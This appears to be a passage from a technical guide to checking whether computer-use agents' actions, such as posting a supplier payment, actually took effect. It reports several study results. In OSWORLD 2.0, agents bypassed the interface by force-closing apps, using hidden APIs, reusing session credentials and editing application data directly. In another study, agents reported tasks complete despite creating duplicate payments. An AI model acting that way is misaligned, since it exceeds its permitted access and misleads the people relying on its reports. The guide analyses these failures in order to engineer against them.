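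| Text entry | 0.95 | 84.4% (the text typed) |
| Drag | 0.76 | scored by distance |
| Scroll | 0.72 | 90.9% (the direction) |
| Key command | 0.66 | 46.4% (the keys pressed) |

An agent has an easier job than this because it knows which action it sent, but the results still indicate which effects are hard to see. Even the best model failed to recover the exact typed text about one time in six, so looking at the whole screen is a weak check on an amount such as 4,180.00. Zooming in on the field, or reading its text from the accessibility tree where there is one, would be safer. The models did worst on key commands, which include shortcuts for saving, whose effects may barely be visible.

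### Marking the differences

If models overlook small changes, ordinary code can point them out. The method of Ma and colleagues, Evidence-First Reflection, compares the two screenshots pixel by pixel and draws a numbered red box around each region that changed. A blue circle shows where the click landed. The model then checks the action in two steps:

- In the first step, it describes the change in each box and sorts out irrelevant ones, such as the clock. It knows that the agent clicked at (519, 232), for example, but not what the click was for.
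- In the second step, it learns the purpose of the click and decides from the remaining changes whether it worked.

Withholding the purpose is meant to stop the model from seeing what it expects to see. In the spreadsheet run, the boxes showed the emptied cells. The agent undid the edit, typed the course again and finished the task.

The researchers compared the method with a conventional single-step check, using four models. On average, it raised task success by 5.94 percentage points on OSWorld-Verified and by 4.95 points on a similar test for Windows. Human reviewers also examined the runs of one model, GUI-Owl-32B, and found that the share of correct verdicts rose from 80.39% to 87.50%.

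GUI-Owl-32B's success rate was 37.86% with the conventional check and 44.83% with the full method. With the boxes but only one step, it was 38.13%, and with two steps but no boxes, it was 42.11%. Most of the gain therefore came from separating the description of the change from the verdict, and the boxes helped mainly when the model had to describe them. Telling the model the purpose during the first step lowered the success rate by 1.38 percentage points.

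The extra model call made each step on OSWorld-Verified 30.8% slower. But the agents needed 11.5% fewer steps, so the time per task rose by only 15.8%, and token use by 14.9%. On the Windows test, the time rose by 13.3% and token use by 17.9%.

The method is better at finding changes than at interpreting them. With the conventional check, 43 failed runs of GUI-Owl-32B came from a misread change and 18 from a wrong verdict on a correctly read change. With the new method, these fell to 14 and 13. In one of the remaining failures, the agent had to save a picture as "export.jpg". The model detected that the name had become "export.jpg.jpg", but attributed the second ending to normal system behaviour and approved the step.

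Its instructions may encourage some leniency. Under them, an adjusted value counts as successful if it is "very close to the target", which makes sense for the brightness of a photo. Instructions for an agent that enters payments need to require that amounts match exactly.

### Continue, wait, repair or stop

A check is useful only if its result changes what the agent does next. For the supplier payment, the four possible decisions might look like this:

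| What the check shows | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted change and no other | Continue | 4,180.00 is in the Amount field and the other fields are as before |
| No change yet, or a half-drawn screen | Wait and look again | The supplier list is still loading |
| A wrong change that the agent can undo | Repair | The amount is in the Reference field, so the agent clears it and types it again in the right place |
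| An unclear result after an action that it cannot undo | Stop | The connection freezes just after the click on Post |

Published systems are often weakest at repair. In another run from Ma and colleagues, an agent had to move a table to the bottom of a slide. The check correctly detected that a drag had moved the text instead of the table, but the agent kept moving things without undoing the drag. Later steps passed their own checks, and the agent saved a slide with the wrong layout. It needed a rule requiring it to restore the last good state before trying anything else.

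When EchoPath replays a stored run, it handles each action by reusing the stored version, substituting an input that the procedure allows to vary, adjusting where to click, or rejecting the step. After a rejection, it checks whether the rest of the situation still fits the procedure. If only the target is hard to find, a model locates it for that one step and the replay continues. If the wrong application is open or a required document is missing, EchoPath abandons the stored procedure and the agent makes a new plan. Distinguishing these cases is useful for any agent, because searching harder for the Post button won't help if the wrong ledger is open.

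EchoPath also takes a screenshot before and after every action, even if the action raises an error, which helps people diagnose failures later. It does not count the absence of an error as success, and it turns a run into a reusable procedure only if a separate check of the final result has passed.

### Checking at milestones

Checking every action with a model is expensive, and many actions are easy to repeat. An agent can instead check after a group of actions, such as filling in a whole form. The best group size depends on the cost of a check and the risk of an error.

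As a rough model, let each action cost 1 unit and each check *c* units, and let each action go wrong unnoticed with a small probability *p*. The agent checks after every *k* actions and repeats the whole group if it finds an error. The extra cost per action is then about

*c*/*k* + *pk*

The first term is the work spent on checking, and the second is the work that has to be repeated. Their sum is smallest when *k* = √(*c*/*p*). If a check takes half as much work as an action and 2% of actions go wrong, the best group size is five actions. The extra work is then about 0.2 units per action, compared with 0.52 for checking every time.

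The formula assumes that repeating the group of actions does no harm, which is true of typing into a form but not of pressing Post. Milestones should therefore be placed according to the consequences of the actions as well as their number. The payment example needs a check of every field just before Post, however recently the agent last looked, and another check straight afterwards. Checks that take little compute, such as using ordinary code to confirm that the target has not moved, can still run before every click.

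None of these studies compares the same agent with checks at every step and with checks at milestones, but Yu and colleagues did test an agent that chose when to check. When they removed the automatic captures, Claude Opus 5 requested 0.86 looks per GUI action in GIMP and 0.66 in Writer. A capable model therefore chose to check most of its actions but not all of them, and it lost no task because of a skipped check.

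When EchoPath replays a task, its code matches each target before the click and calls a model only if something does not fit. Zhao and colleagues took 159 OSWorld tasks that an agent had already completed once and replayed them at a different screen resolution. They compared EchoPath with Synapse, which gives the model an earlier run as an example and has it plan every step again. Both used OpenAI's Codex agent.

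| | EchoPath replay | New planning with an example |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 91.2% | 91.8% |
| Median tokens | 20,370 | 586,386 |
| Median time | 127.5 seconds | 315.7 seconds |

Most of the saving comes from not planning the task again rather than from making fewer checks. Still, the result suggests that a familiar procedure can run with little supervision by a model and succeed about as often. But 14 of the 159 tasks failed on replay even though the same procedure had worked before. The benchmark's scoring program found those failures by examining the final result, and a company that replays stored payments would need its own check to find such failures.

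## Confirming that the record changed

Checks made during a run mostly rely on what the interface shows, and an interface can show that a command was sent without showing whether it worked. An indicator light at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had this flaw. On the morning of 28 March 1979, several pumps stopped, pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened, as it should, to let out steam and water. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had dropped enough for the valve to close. The light showed only that the power holding the valve open had gone off, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had shut.

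The valve was in fact stuck open for two hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the cooling system lost more than a third of its water. Some of it left through a drain line that the operators had opened because another instrument's reading made them think the system was too full.

The operators had better evidence about the valve. The pipe leading away from it reached 285°F, above the 200°F that an emergency procedure listed as the sign of an open valve. But a small leak had kept that pipe near 200°F before the accident, so the operators were used to high readings, and the shift supervisor attributed the extra heat to the valve's brief opening. More than 100 alarms were also going off. The light, poor training and confusing procedures all contributed to the accident. US regulators later required plants to show the position of such valves or the flow in the pipe leading away from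 them.

### Confirming a command by its result

Power companies face the same problem when they open a circuit breaker from a distant control room. IEC 61850, the international standard for communication in substations, offers two levels of control. With "normal security", the device only confirms that it has accepted the command. With "enhanced security", the device also monitors the breaker and sends a second message when the breaker reaches its new position, or a failure message if it doesn't reach it in time.

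The standard allows four position values: open, closed, in between and invalid. The reading usually comes from two contacts, one for each end position, so a fault that switches on both produces an invalid reading instead of a false "closed". Software that enters payments needs similar values, because a draft awaiting approval is neither a posted payment nor a missing one.

In 1984, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark made a more general case, known as the end-to-end argument. Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The network may check every packet, but errors can still damage the file when the first computer reads its disk, when either computer copies data in memory, or when the second computer writes to its own disk. Even with a perfect network, the reliable method is to read the finished copy back from the second disk, calculate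 a checksum (a short number that depends on the file's whole contents) and compare it with the original's.

They had seen such a failure in a machine that passed data between networks. While copying data from one part of its memory to another, it swapped two neighbouring bytes about once per million bytes. The checks on each network link missed the fault because the damage happened between links. Programmers eventually had to compare their corrupted files with old printouts.

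The argument also applies to acknowledgements. An early computer network notified the sender when a message had reached the destination computer. This was of little use to programs because it didn't show whether the computer had acted on the message, which only the receiving program could confirm.

Intermediate checks, such as an agent's checks on each click, are still useful, but even when they all pass, somebody has to look at the stored record.

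### Ranking the evidence

An old accounts package offers several ways to look. This table ranks them roughly by how little they share with the screen and session that made the entry:

| Evidence | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success message or cleared form | Entries that the package visibly rejects | Lost writes, wrong fields, drafts | Almost nothing |
| Reopening the record | Shortened references, amounts in the wrong field | Data that only the current session can see | A few clicks |
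| Reopening it in a new session | Entries that never became permanent | Duplicates and changes in records that nobody opens | A second login and about a minute |
| Report or export | Missing, duplicate or unposted entries, and wrong totals | Fields that the report leaves out, and recent entries if it uses an old copy | Minutes, or a wait until the next day |
| Read-only database query | Exact stored values, duplicates, changes in related tables | Whether the package treats the row as a valid payment | Permission, knowledge of the tables, upkeep after updates |
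| Acknowledgement from outside, such as a bank statement | Unsent bank files, rejected payments, the wrong recipient | A payment recorded against the wrong invoice | Hours or days, and work to match the entries |

A new session is worth the extra login because databases group changes into transactions, which become permanent only when the program commits them. Until then, normally only the session that made the changes can see them. An agent that reopens the payment in the same session could therefore read a complete, correct record that disappears when the connection drops. Over a remote desktop, closing the window often leaves the session running, so the agent has to sign out before it signs in again.

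A report usually selects and totals records using different code from the entry screen. For example, a list of posted payments leaves out drafts, so an entry still awaiting approval will be missing even if its own screen looks complete.

A query shows the data most exactly, but somebody has to know what the data mean. A status of "P" might stand for posted or pending. Some packages keep deleted records and flag them, so a query that ignores the flag will count a cancelled payment as a real one. Some query settings also return changes that the package has not committed, which is the problem a new session was supposed to solve.

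A bank statement covers the last stage, but if it shows only one total for all the payments sent that night, the company also needs the bank's itemised report. That report cannot show whether the ledger marked the right invoice as paid, so evidence from the bottom of the table does not replace checking the record.

Checks add most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose that 2% of entries fail and that the form clears after every successful entry and after half of the failures. If the form has cleared, the chance that the entry failed is

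(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98) ≈ 1%

Suppose, for illustration, that an entry still has a 1% chance of having failed after the agent sees the form clear. If a check in a new session misses 5% of such failures and passes every good entry, a pass lowers that chance to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Looking at the cleared form again would leave it at 1%, because the second look misses exactly the same failures as the first. Likewise, five screenshots of one confirmation page give an agent only one piece of evidence.

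### False alarms from caches and delayed copies

A read-back can also miss a record that exists. Programs keep recently used data in a temporary store, called a cache, so they don't have to fetch it again. If the agent opened the supplier's payment history before posting the payment, the package may still show the old list afterwards, without the new payment. Large systems often run reports and queries on a copy of the database to reduce the load on the main one. This copy may be seconds behind, or a day behind if it refreshes overnight.

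An agent that takes an old list as proof of failure may pay again, so it needs to know how recent the data are before it treats a missing record as evidence. If the package would have posted the payment at time *t*, and the copy includes everything up to time *u*, a missing payment is evidence of failure only if *u* is later than *t*. Many reports print the time of their data. If one doesn't, the checker can look for an entry that somebody made after the agent's. If the report includes that entry but not the payment, delay is an unlikely explanation, provided that the copy receives changes in order.

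Finding the payment in an old copy of the data is good evidence that the package stored it, though somebody may have cancelled it since. An old copy is less reliable for checking that something has *not* changed. If the agent changed the supplier's bank account number this morning, last night's copy will still show the old number, and the check will pass when it should fail. This kind of check needs current data or a copy made after the run ended.

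People stop reacting to a check that often raises false alarms, as the operators did with the hot pipe. Waiting for the copy to catch up is better than teaching staff to ignore the result. If the copy hasn't caught up by the deadline, the result should be "unresolved".

### Letting a model look for the evidence

Someone has to decide which record to open and when to stop looking. VeriCUA, the system from Wang and colleagues that marks each check as satisfied, violated or unresolved, gives these decisions to one model and the clicking to another:

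1. The first model, the judge, receives the task, the agent's list of actions and the latest screenshots. It writes three to five checks and marks each one. Its instructions tell it not to accept entries such as "saved" or "clicked Submit" in the list of actions as evidence.
2. If the marks already settle the outcome, the judge gives its verdict and the process ends.
3. Otherwise a second model, the probe, receives the unresolved checks. It opens menus, files and pages in the live system, with at most 15 steps per round, and returns updated marks with screenshots.
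4. The judge updates its verdict, and may send the probe out once more.

The choice of check strongly affects whether the probe can settle the question. For the presentation that needs notes on every slide, GPT-5.4, acting as judge, asked the probe to compare all the slides with the source. The probe kept scrolling, and the run ended without a verdict. The trained judge asked for a slide with no notes, and the probe found one, which showed that the task was incomplete. In another task, the agent had to disable Presenter Console. The trained judge named the setting and its menu, and the probe confirmed the change in two steps. Another check named only the setting, and the probe spent nine steps without finding it.

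Wang and colleagues compared the verdicts with the results of the benchmarks' own scoring programs, on 414 desktop, 100 phone and 100 web runs. The last column is the plain average of the other three:

| Method | Desktop | Phone | Web | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking recorded screenshots only (best of three methods) | 71.50% | 73.00% | 51.00% | 65.17% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge, with instructions only | 81.88% | 64.00% | 58.50% | 68.13% |
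| Small model as judge, with instructions only | 73.73% | 73.50% | 61.50% | 69.58% |
| Same small model after training | 82.00% | 77.50% | 62.75% | 74.08% |

Judges given only instructions averaged between 68% and 70%, from a model with 4 billion parameters up to GPT-5.4, but smaller models did worse. The other two screenshot methods averaged 62.5% and 63.2%. These methods differ from VeriCUA in more than the probe, so a better comparison is the trained judge with its probe switched off. Its agreement on the desktop tasks fell from 82.00% to 74.09%. Looking at the live system therefore added about eight points, mostly in the first round of probing.

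The size of the probe hardly mattered. Agreement was 82.07% with 4 billion parameters and 82.00% with 35 billion. This supports the claim by Wang and colleagues that knowing what to check is the harder part, at least on these tasks. Still, at 82% agreement, the verdict is wrong or missing in nearly one case out of five, which would be far too unreliable as the only check on payments. On websites, the training added only 1.25 points.

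The training also encouraged choices that don't suit payments. A correct verdict earned 1 point without probing and 0.7 with it. A wrong one cost 0.7 points without probing and 0.3 with it. If the judge would be right with probability *p* from the screenshots and with probability *q* after probing, probing has the higher expected score when

*q* − 0.3 > 1.7*p* − 0.7

Even a probe that always settles the question (*q* = 1) is worth using only if *p* is below about 82%, so the judge learns to skip the probe when it is 85% sure. The scoring deducted a full point for an unresolved verdict, more than for any wrong answer. That suits scoring many practice runs cheaply, but a company would want the larger penalty on wrong answers. A clerk can look into an unresolved payment, but nobody will look into one that a judge has wrongly approved.

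The system is meant for scoring practice runs. Wang and colleagues used its verdicts as the reward in training an agent, and measured the share of tasks that the agent completed at least once in four attempts. Overall, the share rose from 43.93% to 47.14%, or nine more tasks out of 280. On tasks that involve several applications, which were not part of the agent's training, it rose from 17.57% to 22.97%, or four more tasks out of 74. When the untrained judge supplied the rewards instead, the overall share was 45.71%, four tasks fewer than with the system's verdicts. The results are encouraging, but the differences are so small that repeating the training might change the ranking.

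### When looking changes the record

A probe works in the system it is checking and can disturb it. It might discard an unsaved entry by pressing Escape to close a window, or open a record and lock it so that colleagues cannot edit it. VeriCUA's instructions forbid the probe to save, edit or delete anything, but they do not prevent a misplaced click. Similarly, Huawei's openJiuwen agent runs commands to inspect the machine before it starts a task, and *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* acknowledges that only an instruction keeps those commands from changing files.

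An agent can start the same task many times from the same prepared machine, but repeating a run may not reproduce its final state, and the first probe may alter that state. When training VeriCUA, Wang and colleagues therefore allowed one verification attempt per finished run and recorded the true outcome before the probe began.

The test repeated each run to give every checker a fresh copy of the final state. It included only runs that ended the same way in six repetitions, which excluded runs where timing or chance affected the result. Such runs occur in real work and may be harder to check.

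A company can't replay its ledger for each checker, but it can give the checker a read-only account. This works better than instructing the checker not to change anything, because the software will block a mistaken click on Save. The checker should also record what it sees before opening other screens, and leave the agent's own session alone. If that session still holds an unsaved entry, the checker should report it as unsaved and let somebody decide what to do with it.

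### Writing through the screen and reading from the file

The agent can make an entry through the screen and read the result by another route. The openJiuwen agent, for example, can edit a presentation by clicking and then use a tool that reads the fonts, colours, cell values and layout from the saved file. The file leaves out unsaved changes, so the harness counts the edits in each window since the last save shortcut and reminds the model to save after six. Saving through a menu doesn't reset the count, so some reminders are unnecessary.

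The results are consistent with a benefit from reading files, but nobody has isolated it. With the same model, openJiuwen beat Anthropic's agent by 17.0 points on presentations, 20.0 on email and 20.8 on operating-system tasks, where success often depends on the exact contents of a file or setting. But the two systems differ in many other ways. The experiment that removed openJiuwen's checks after each action left file reading in place, so it does not measure that benefit.

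Two failures in that experiment show the limits of checking a saved file. In one, the task was to change uppercase text to lowercase. The agent converted only passages written entirely in capitals and confirmed the change in the saved file, but the expected answer had every letter in lowercase. Because the agent checked the file against its own reading of the task, it could not catch the mistake. In the other, the agent flipped an image, saved it and checked the file, but the benchmark's scoring program failed to export a copy from the image editor and marked the task as failed. In that case, the agent's check may have been better than the benchmark's.

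Business software rarely keeps its records in a document that an agent can open. The agent can instead check them through an export or a query from a read-only account. Exports are useful even when the information is on the screen, because ordinary code can compare the amounts exactly.

### Why agents should not write directly

If an agent can read a file or database directly, it may also be able to write to it, which is often faster than clicking. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks, or 72 of 216 runs. The figure covers several kinds of behaviour, and one run can fall under more than one:

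| Runs out of 108 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the system environment | 6 | 35 |
| Forced an application to close | 11 | 12 |
| Changed an application's internal data directly | 6 | 1 |
| Used a hidden API | 6 | 3 |
| Reused login credentials from a session | 7 | 5 |
| Any of these | 27 | 45 |

Most of the cases were changes to the system or forced closures. Agents directly changed the internal data behind an application in only seven of the 216 runs (about 3%). The other cases still affect verification. For example, forcing a program to close can destroy unsaved work that the agent has already counted as done.

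A direct write can break an application's rules because a record is rarely a single row. When a clerk posts a payment, the application may check that the accounting period is open and that the amount is within the clerk's limit. It then assigns the next document number, reduces the supplier's balance, marks the invoice as paid, updates the general ledger and writes a line in the change log. An agent that adds a row directly to the payments table skips the other steps. If it then queries that table, it finds its own row and the check passes, although the supplier's balance is wrong and the invoice is still open.

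*OSWORLD 2.0* has another example of this problem in office documents, besides the spreadsheet in which GPT-5.5 overwrote a row by editing the file. One task asked for an animated slide in the style of a video tutorial, made of objects that a person could edit in the presentation program. GPT-5.5 found the right effects in the tutorial but built the animation as a series of finished pictures. A check of the file's structure would show the difference, which would hardly be visible in a screenshot.

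Direct writing works for some tasks. One in the benchmark could be completed either through the interface or by editing the stored data. Across all 108 tasks, GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code, files or APIs in 77 runs and completed 14 tasks, while Opus 4.7 worked mainly that way in 15 runs and completed 15 tasks. These results give no sign that direct writing raises the completion rate, but the models differ in too many ways to settle which route is better. An official API differs from direct writing because it normally applies the same rules as the screen. Without one, an accounts package is safest if the agent has permission to write only through the screen.

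### Reading back the supplier payment

Suppose the agent clicks Post at 14:32 for the payment of 4,180.00 to supplier 2217, and the form goes blank. The table of required facts is ready, as are the values recorded before the run, including the 9,730.00 the company owed this supplier.

The checker signs in to a new session with a view-only account. It first searches for payments with the reference INV-20731 and finds none. If it stopped there, it would report the payment as missing. But a search by reference works only if the package stored the reference correctly, so the checker also lists all of the day's payments to supplier 2217, and then all entries under the agent's login in case the payment went to another supplier. Both lists contain the same new payment, and the checker opens it:

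| Fact | Before the run | Expected now | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to supplier 2217 today | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Amount | none | 4,180.00 | 4,180.00 |
| Reference | none | INV-20731 | INV-2073 |
| Status | none | Posted | Posted |
| Amount owed to the supplier | 9,730.00 | 5,550.00 | 5,550.00 |
| Status of invoice INV-20731 | Unpaid | Paid | Unpaid |
| Supplier's bank account | Recorded number | Same number | Same number |

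The reference field holds only eight characters, so the package dropped the last digit and could not match the payment to its invoice. The amount and balance are correct, so a check of those alone would have passed. But the invoice is still open, and somebody may pay it again next week. The checker reports that the payment exists but is not linked to its invoice. A clerk can link the two in the package rather than entering the payment again, which would duplicate it. The checker then repeats the read-back.

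The checker then exports the day's payments as a text file, and ordinary code compares the supplier number, amount and reference with those on the approved invoice. The code first checks the time of the data, because an export that uses a copy of the database from 14:00 will not include the payment yet. The checker also looks in the supplier's change log for any change to the bank account number during the run.

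At this point the company knows that the package has stored the payment, but the money has not moved. After 23:00, a scheduled program checks that the bank file contains exactly one line paying 4,180.00 to the supplier's account, and that the transmission log shows the bank received the file. By the end of the next working day, it checks for the payment in the bank's itemised report. If the bank has rejected the payment, the ledger may still show the invoice as paid until somebody records the rejection.

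## Deciding whether to retry when the outcome is unknown

In the earlier supplier payment example, the form went blank. Suppose instead that the agent clicks Post at 14:32 and the remote desktop freezes with the completed form still on the screen. The click may never have reached the server. The package may have stored the payment, but the updated screen never arrived. Or the click may be waiting in a queue, and the package will store the payment a minute from now. The agent has to decide whether to click again, but the frozen screen looks the same in all three cases.

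### The Two Generals problem

Computer scientists explain this difficulty with a story about two armies camped on hills on either side of an enemy in a valley. The armies win only if they attack together, and their generals can agree on a time only by sending messengers through the valley, where the enemy may capture them. One general sends the message "attack at dawn" and hears nothing back. The general can't tell whether the enemy caught the messenger on the way out, in which case the other general doesn't know the plan, or caught the messenger bringing the answer, in which case the other general is ready to attack.

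Sending more messages does not solve the problem. If some exchange of messages could guarantee a joint attack, there would be a shortest such exchange. Its guarantee would have to hold even if the enemy captured the last messenger, so the generals could leave out the last message. But then a shorter exchange would also work, which is a contradiction.

An agent is better off than the generals because it can usually check the ledger later. Until it does, it has to risk either missing or duplicate payments. Never repeating a click enters each payment at most once, so some will be missing, while repeating the click until a confirmation appears enters each payment at least once, so some will be duplicated. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* notes that either policy alone is relatively simple to follow. Entering each payment exactly once requires more information or help from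 the receiving system.

### How often agents duplicate an action

The best measurements come from agents that call APIs, because researchers can suppress a reply on purpose and then count the effects. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran nine models through 25,930 episodes with six simulated services, including billing, email and ticketing. The instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once, and a hidden ledger recorded what did happen. These are the shares of episodes with a duplicate:

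| What happened to the request | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply timed out | 0.5% | 18% |
| It took effect, but the service returned an error | 8% | 47% |
| It timed out and took effect 90 seconds later | 56% | about 70% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 75% |

When a reply was lost, the frontier models nearly always looked for the record, found it and continued without resending the request. This check didn't work when the request was delayed, because the models found no record and sent the request again, and both requests took effect. When a request was delivered twice, there was no error to prompt the agent to check.

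The agent reported the task as complete in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate. When Li removed the explicit instruction to act exactly once, duplicates after late requests rose from 58% to 71% among the six models in that comparison.

Models differed more in a test in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026), where an app returned the same error whether or not it had carried out the agent's request. An agent mishandled the error if it repeated a request that had taken effect, or never repeated one that had not. Claude Fable 5.1 mishandled it in 11.8% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 77.5%. Across all 16 models, 41.3% of the mishandled runs produced a duplicate effect, and in another 51.2% the app refused the repeat. Only 0.2% of these runs left out a necessary action, so agents err almost entirely towards repeating requests. Combining these figures gives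 a real duplicate in about 4% of Fable 5.1's runs and 29% of Sonnet 5's.

Automatic retries are worse. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that repeats a call up to three times after any error. When the acknowledgement went missing, the rule caused duplicates in 53.33% of trials, and in all 400 trials on five tasks whose services had no protection against repeats. The models were small, but a better model would not help if software beneath it does the retrying. In Li's study, such retries cut the share of episodes with every action done exactly once from 72% to 50%.

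Published figures for agents that work through screens measure repeated actions, not duplicate effects. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), repeated steps made up 35.9% of the classified failures of phone agents that used the screen. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) found that about 21% of one web agent's actions were repeats, compared with 19% for an agent that planned the whole task in advance. Agents also repeat actions when they work without a GUI. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model made the identical tool call at least three times in a row in 12.4% of its samples. Most of these repeats, such as scrolling again, do no harm.

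Some tests even encourage agents to repeat actions. *WAREX* (2025) exposes web agents to network and server errors that they are meant to handle as a person would, by refreshing the page and trying again. That works for a page that lists products, but refreshing right after a form submission can send the form a second time.

### Stop, search, wait, then decide

A safer procedure after the frozen click on Post has five steps.

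1. Stop sending input. Record the time of the click, the values in the form and the last screen.
2. Search for the payment in a new session, by reference, by supplier and by the agent's login.
3. If the search finds nothing, wait out every known delay and search again.
4. Repeat the action only if a repeat is harmless, or if the evidence shows that the first attempt had no effect and can no longer have one.
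5. Otherwise, hand the case to a person, with the record from step 1 and the results of both searches.

Some agent software already supports the first two steps. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) describes an interface for desktop agents that has a separate status, "effect_unknown", for input that the software may have sent. Its instructions require the agent to inspect the state before any retry.

Step 4 requires more than an empty search because the first click may not have taken effect yet. Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this. Suppose a request times out and either never takes effect or takes effect after a delay δ. An agent that is sure to finish the task in the first case must resend the request within some time *T*. If δ is longer than *T* plus the time λ that a new record takes to become visible, the agent has seen the same things in both cases when it resends. It therefore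 resends in the second case too and creates a duplicate.

The proof allows one exception for an agent that can only check. If no request can take longer than a known limit Δ, the agent can wait until Δ + λ after the click and then search. For example, if the package drops any request after two minutes and new payments appear in its list within three, a search at 14:37 or later, at least five minutes after the click, shows whether the payment went through. The agent has to allow for both delays. In Li's main experiment, agents waited at least a minute before resending a late request in 123 episodes, and all 123 ended with a duplicate. Nearly all had waited long enough for the search index to update, but not for the request itself.

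Li also tested fixed waits, with the following shares of episodes in which every action took effect exactly once:

| Rule | Request always 90 seconds late | Request 40 seconds to 2 hours late | Mean simulated time, varying delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed wait | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |

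Waiting works well when the limit is short and known. Few old software packages document the limit, so a company may have to ask the supplier or measure the delays itself. The company can also remove the uncertainty by ending the frozen session on the server, if an administrator can confirm that no work from that session is still running.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, use software around the agent to decide whether to retry. After an unclear reply, the software waits and then checks whether the action took effect. If the check returns "true", the step ends as a success. If it returns "unknown", the software waits again, and it repeats the action only if the check returns "false". The software can still duplicate the action if the check returns "false" while the first request is on its way.

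Asking a human is often the right result. In Li's study, when a service gave agents no way to look up what they had written, frontier models asked a human operator in 87% of the episodes where the request had taken effect or later would, and duplicated 13% of the writes. Where they could look, they relied on the search and duplicated 28% to 31%. A safety layer can also increase duplicates, as a misleading search does. Given notice that a safety layer would verify before any repeat, GPT-6 Sol asked for help less often, and its duplicates after late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

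### Idempotent actions and keys

An action is idempotent if repeating it does not change the result further. Setting an invoice's status to "Approved" twice leaves it approved, but adding a payment twice records two payments. Shopify's *Idempotent requests* treats updates and deletions as idempotent, with some exceptions. After a delay, an agent needs to check the record before repeating even an idempotent update. If a colleague puts the invoice on hold at 14:35, repeating the 14:32 approval at 14:40 overrides the hold.

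Payment services make other actions safe to repeat with an idempotency key, a unique piece of text that the client sends with the request. The service stores the key with the result and, if the same key arrives again, returns that result without acting a second time. After a lost reply, the client can therefore retry and "the customer is charged only once" (Stripe, *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*). To catch misuse, Stripe returns an error if a request repeats a key with different details, such as another amount (Stripe, *Idempotent requests*).

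Idempotency keys expire. Stripe may remove them once they are at least 24 hours old, while Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of 30 minutes. An agent that hands a charge with an unknown outcome to a clerk at 17:00 cannot assume that the key will still work the next morning.

The benefit is large where the service supports keys. When Li let every write accept one, agents used them in 98% of episodes, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. When software attached the keys automatically and delays varied widely, 94% of episodes ended with every action done exactly once, in an average of 1.5 minutes. That is better and much faster than waiting an hour. None of the 432 repeats of late requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The agent invented a new key for two other repeats, and both produced duplicates.

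A key therefore has to identify the intended payment, not the attempt. Mansoor and colleagues calculate it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a block of time. If the blocks are an hour long, an attempt at 14:59 and its repeat at 15:01 get different keys, so the keys don't prevent a second payment. Two identical payments that are both intended would get the same key if made within the same hour, and the service would ignore one of them. The invoice number works better because it stays the same for every attempt and differs between debts.

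A key prevents duplicates only if the receiving system recognises it. In tests by Sah and colleagues, only three of the 12 tasks used services that did. Adding keys everywhere eliminated duplicates on those three tasks but lowered the overall duplicate rate only from 53.33% to 45.42%.

Preventing duplicates also doesn't establish whether the original action succeeded. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed an agent system just after its actions had taken effect. When the system had duplicate protection but didn't compare its log with the target system, it created no duplicates, but all 100 outcomes remained ambiguous. An accounts clerk still needs to know whether a supplier has been paid, even if a second payment is impossible.

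### Imitating a key in a free-text field

An ordinary click on Post doesn't include an idempotency key, and AI Engineer's guide to computer use warns against assuming that the click is safe to repeat. But a payment form usually has a description or memo field where the agent can enter a unique reference.

Before it opens the form, the agent builds the reference from the invoice, for example "20731-PAY", and saves it in its own log. It searches the ledger for the reference, then types it into the field and posts the payment. If the screen freezes, it searches the ledger again. If it has to repeat the entry, it uses the same reference, without adding "retry" or a new number.

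The field must be searchable and long enough, and a test entry can show whether it is both. The eight-character field in the earlier read-back would have kept all the distinctive digits if they had come first.

This imitation lacks a real key's most important property, the ability to block duplicates, because the package will accept the same description twice. Two agents could each search for the reference, find nothing and post the payment. The company can avoid that by allowing only one agent at a time to work on an invoice, but a click that takes effect late can still cause a duplicate. The reference does help identify duplicates afterwards. Two entries with the same supplier and amount may be legitimate, but if both are marked "20731-PAY", they are almost certainly one payment entered twice.

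Some accounting packages reject an invoice number that has already been entered for the same supplier. This protects against duplicates much as an idempotency key does, and a rejection shows the agent that an earlier entry exists. That entry may be for a different invoice, however. A package that compares only the first eight characters will reject INV-20732 as a duplicate of INV-20731. The agent should therefore open the earlier entry before concluding that the payment has gone in.

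### A calculation for 1,000 payments

Suppose an agent enters 1,000 payments, and 20 of them end with a frozen screen or a lost reply. The package has recorded 14 of the 20 and will never record the other six, but the agent doesn't know this. Assume that every repeat succeeds and that a search never mistakes another payment for the right one. If the search finds an existing record 95% of the time, it will miss an average of 14 × 0.05 = 0.7 of the 14 records.

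| Rule for the 20 doubtful payments | Expected duplicates | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat all of them | 14 | 0 |
| Repeat none of them | 0 | 6 |
| Search, and repeat if nothing is found | 0.7 | 0 |
| The same, but 5 of the 14 records are not yet visible | 5.45 | 0 |
| The same, but none of the 14 records is visible yet | 14 | 0 |

If a share *v* of the 14 records is visible when the search runs, the expected number of duplicates is

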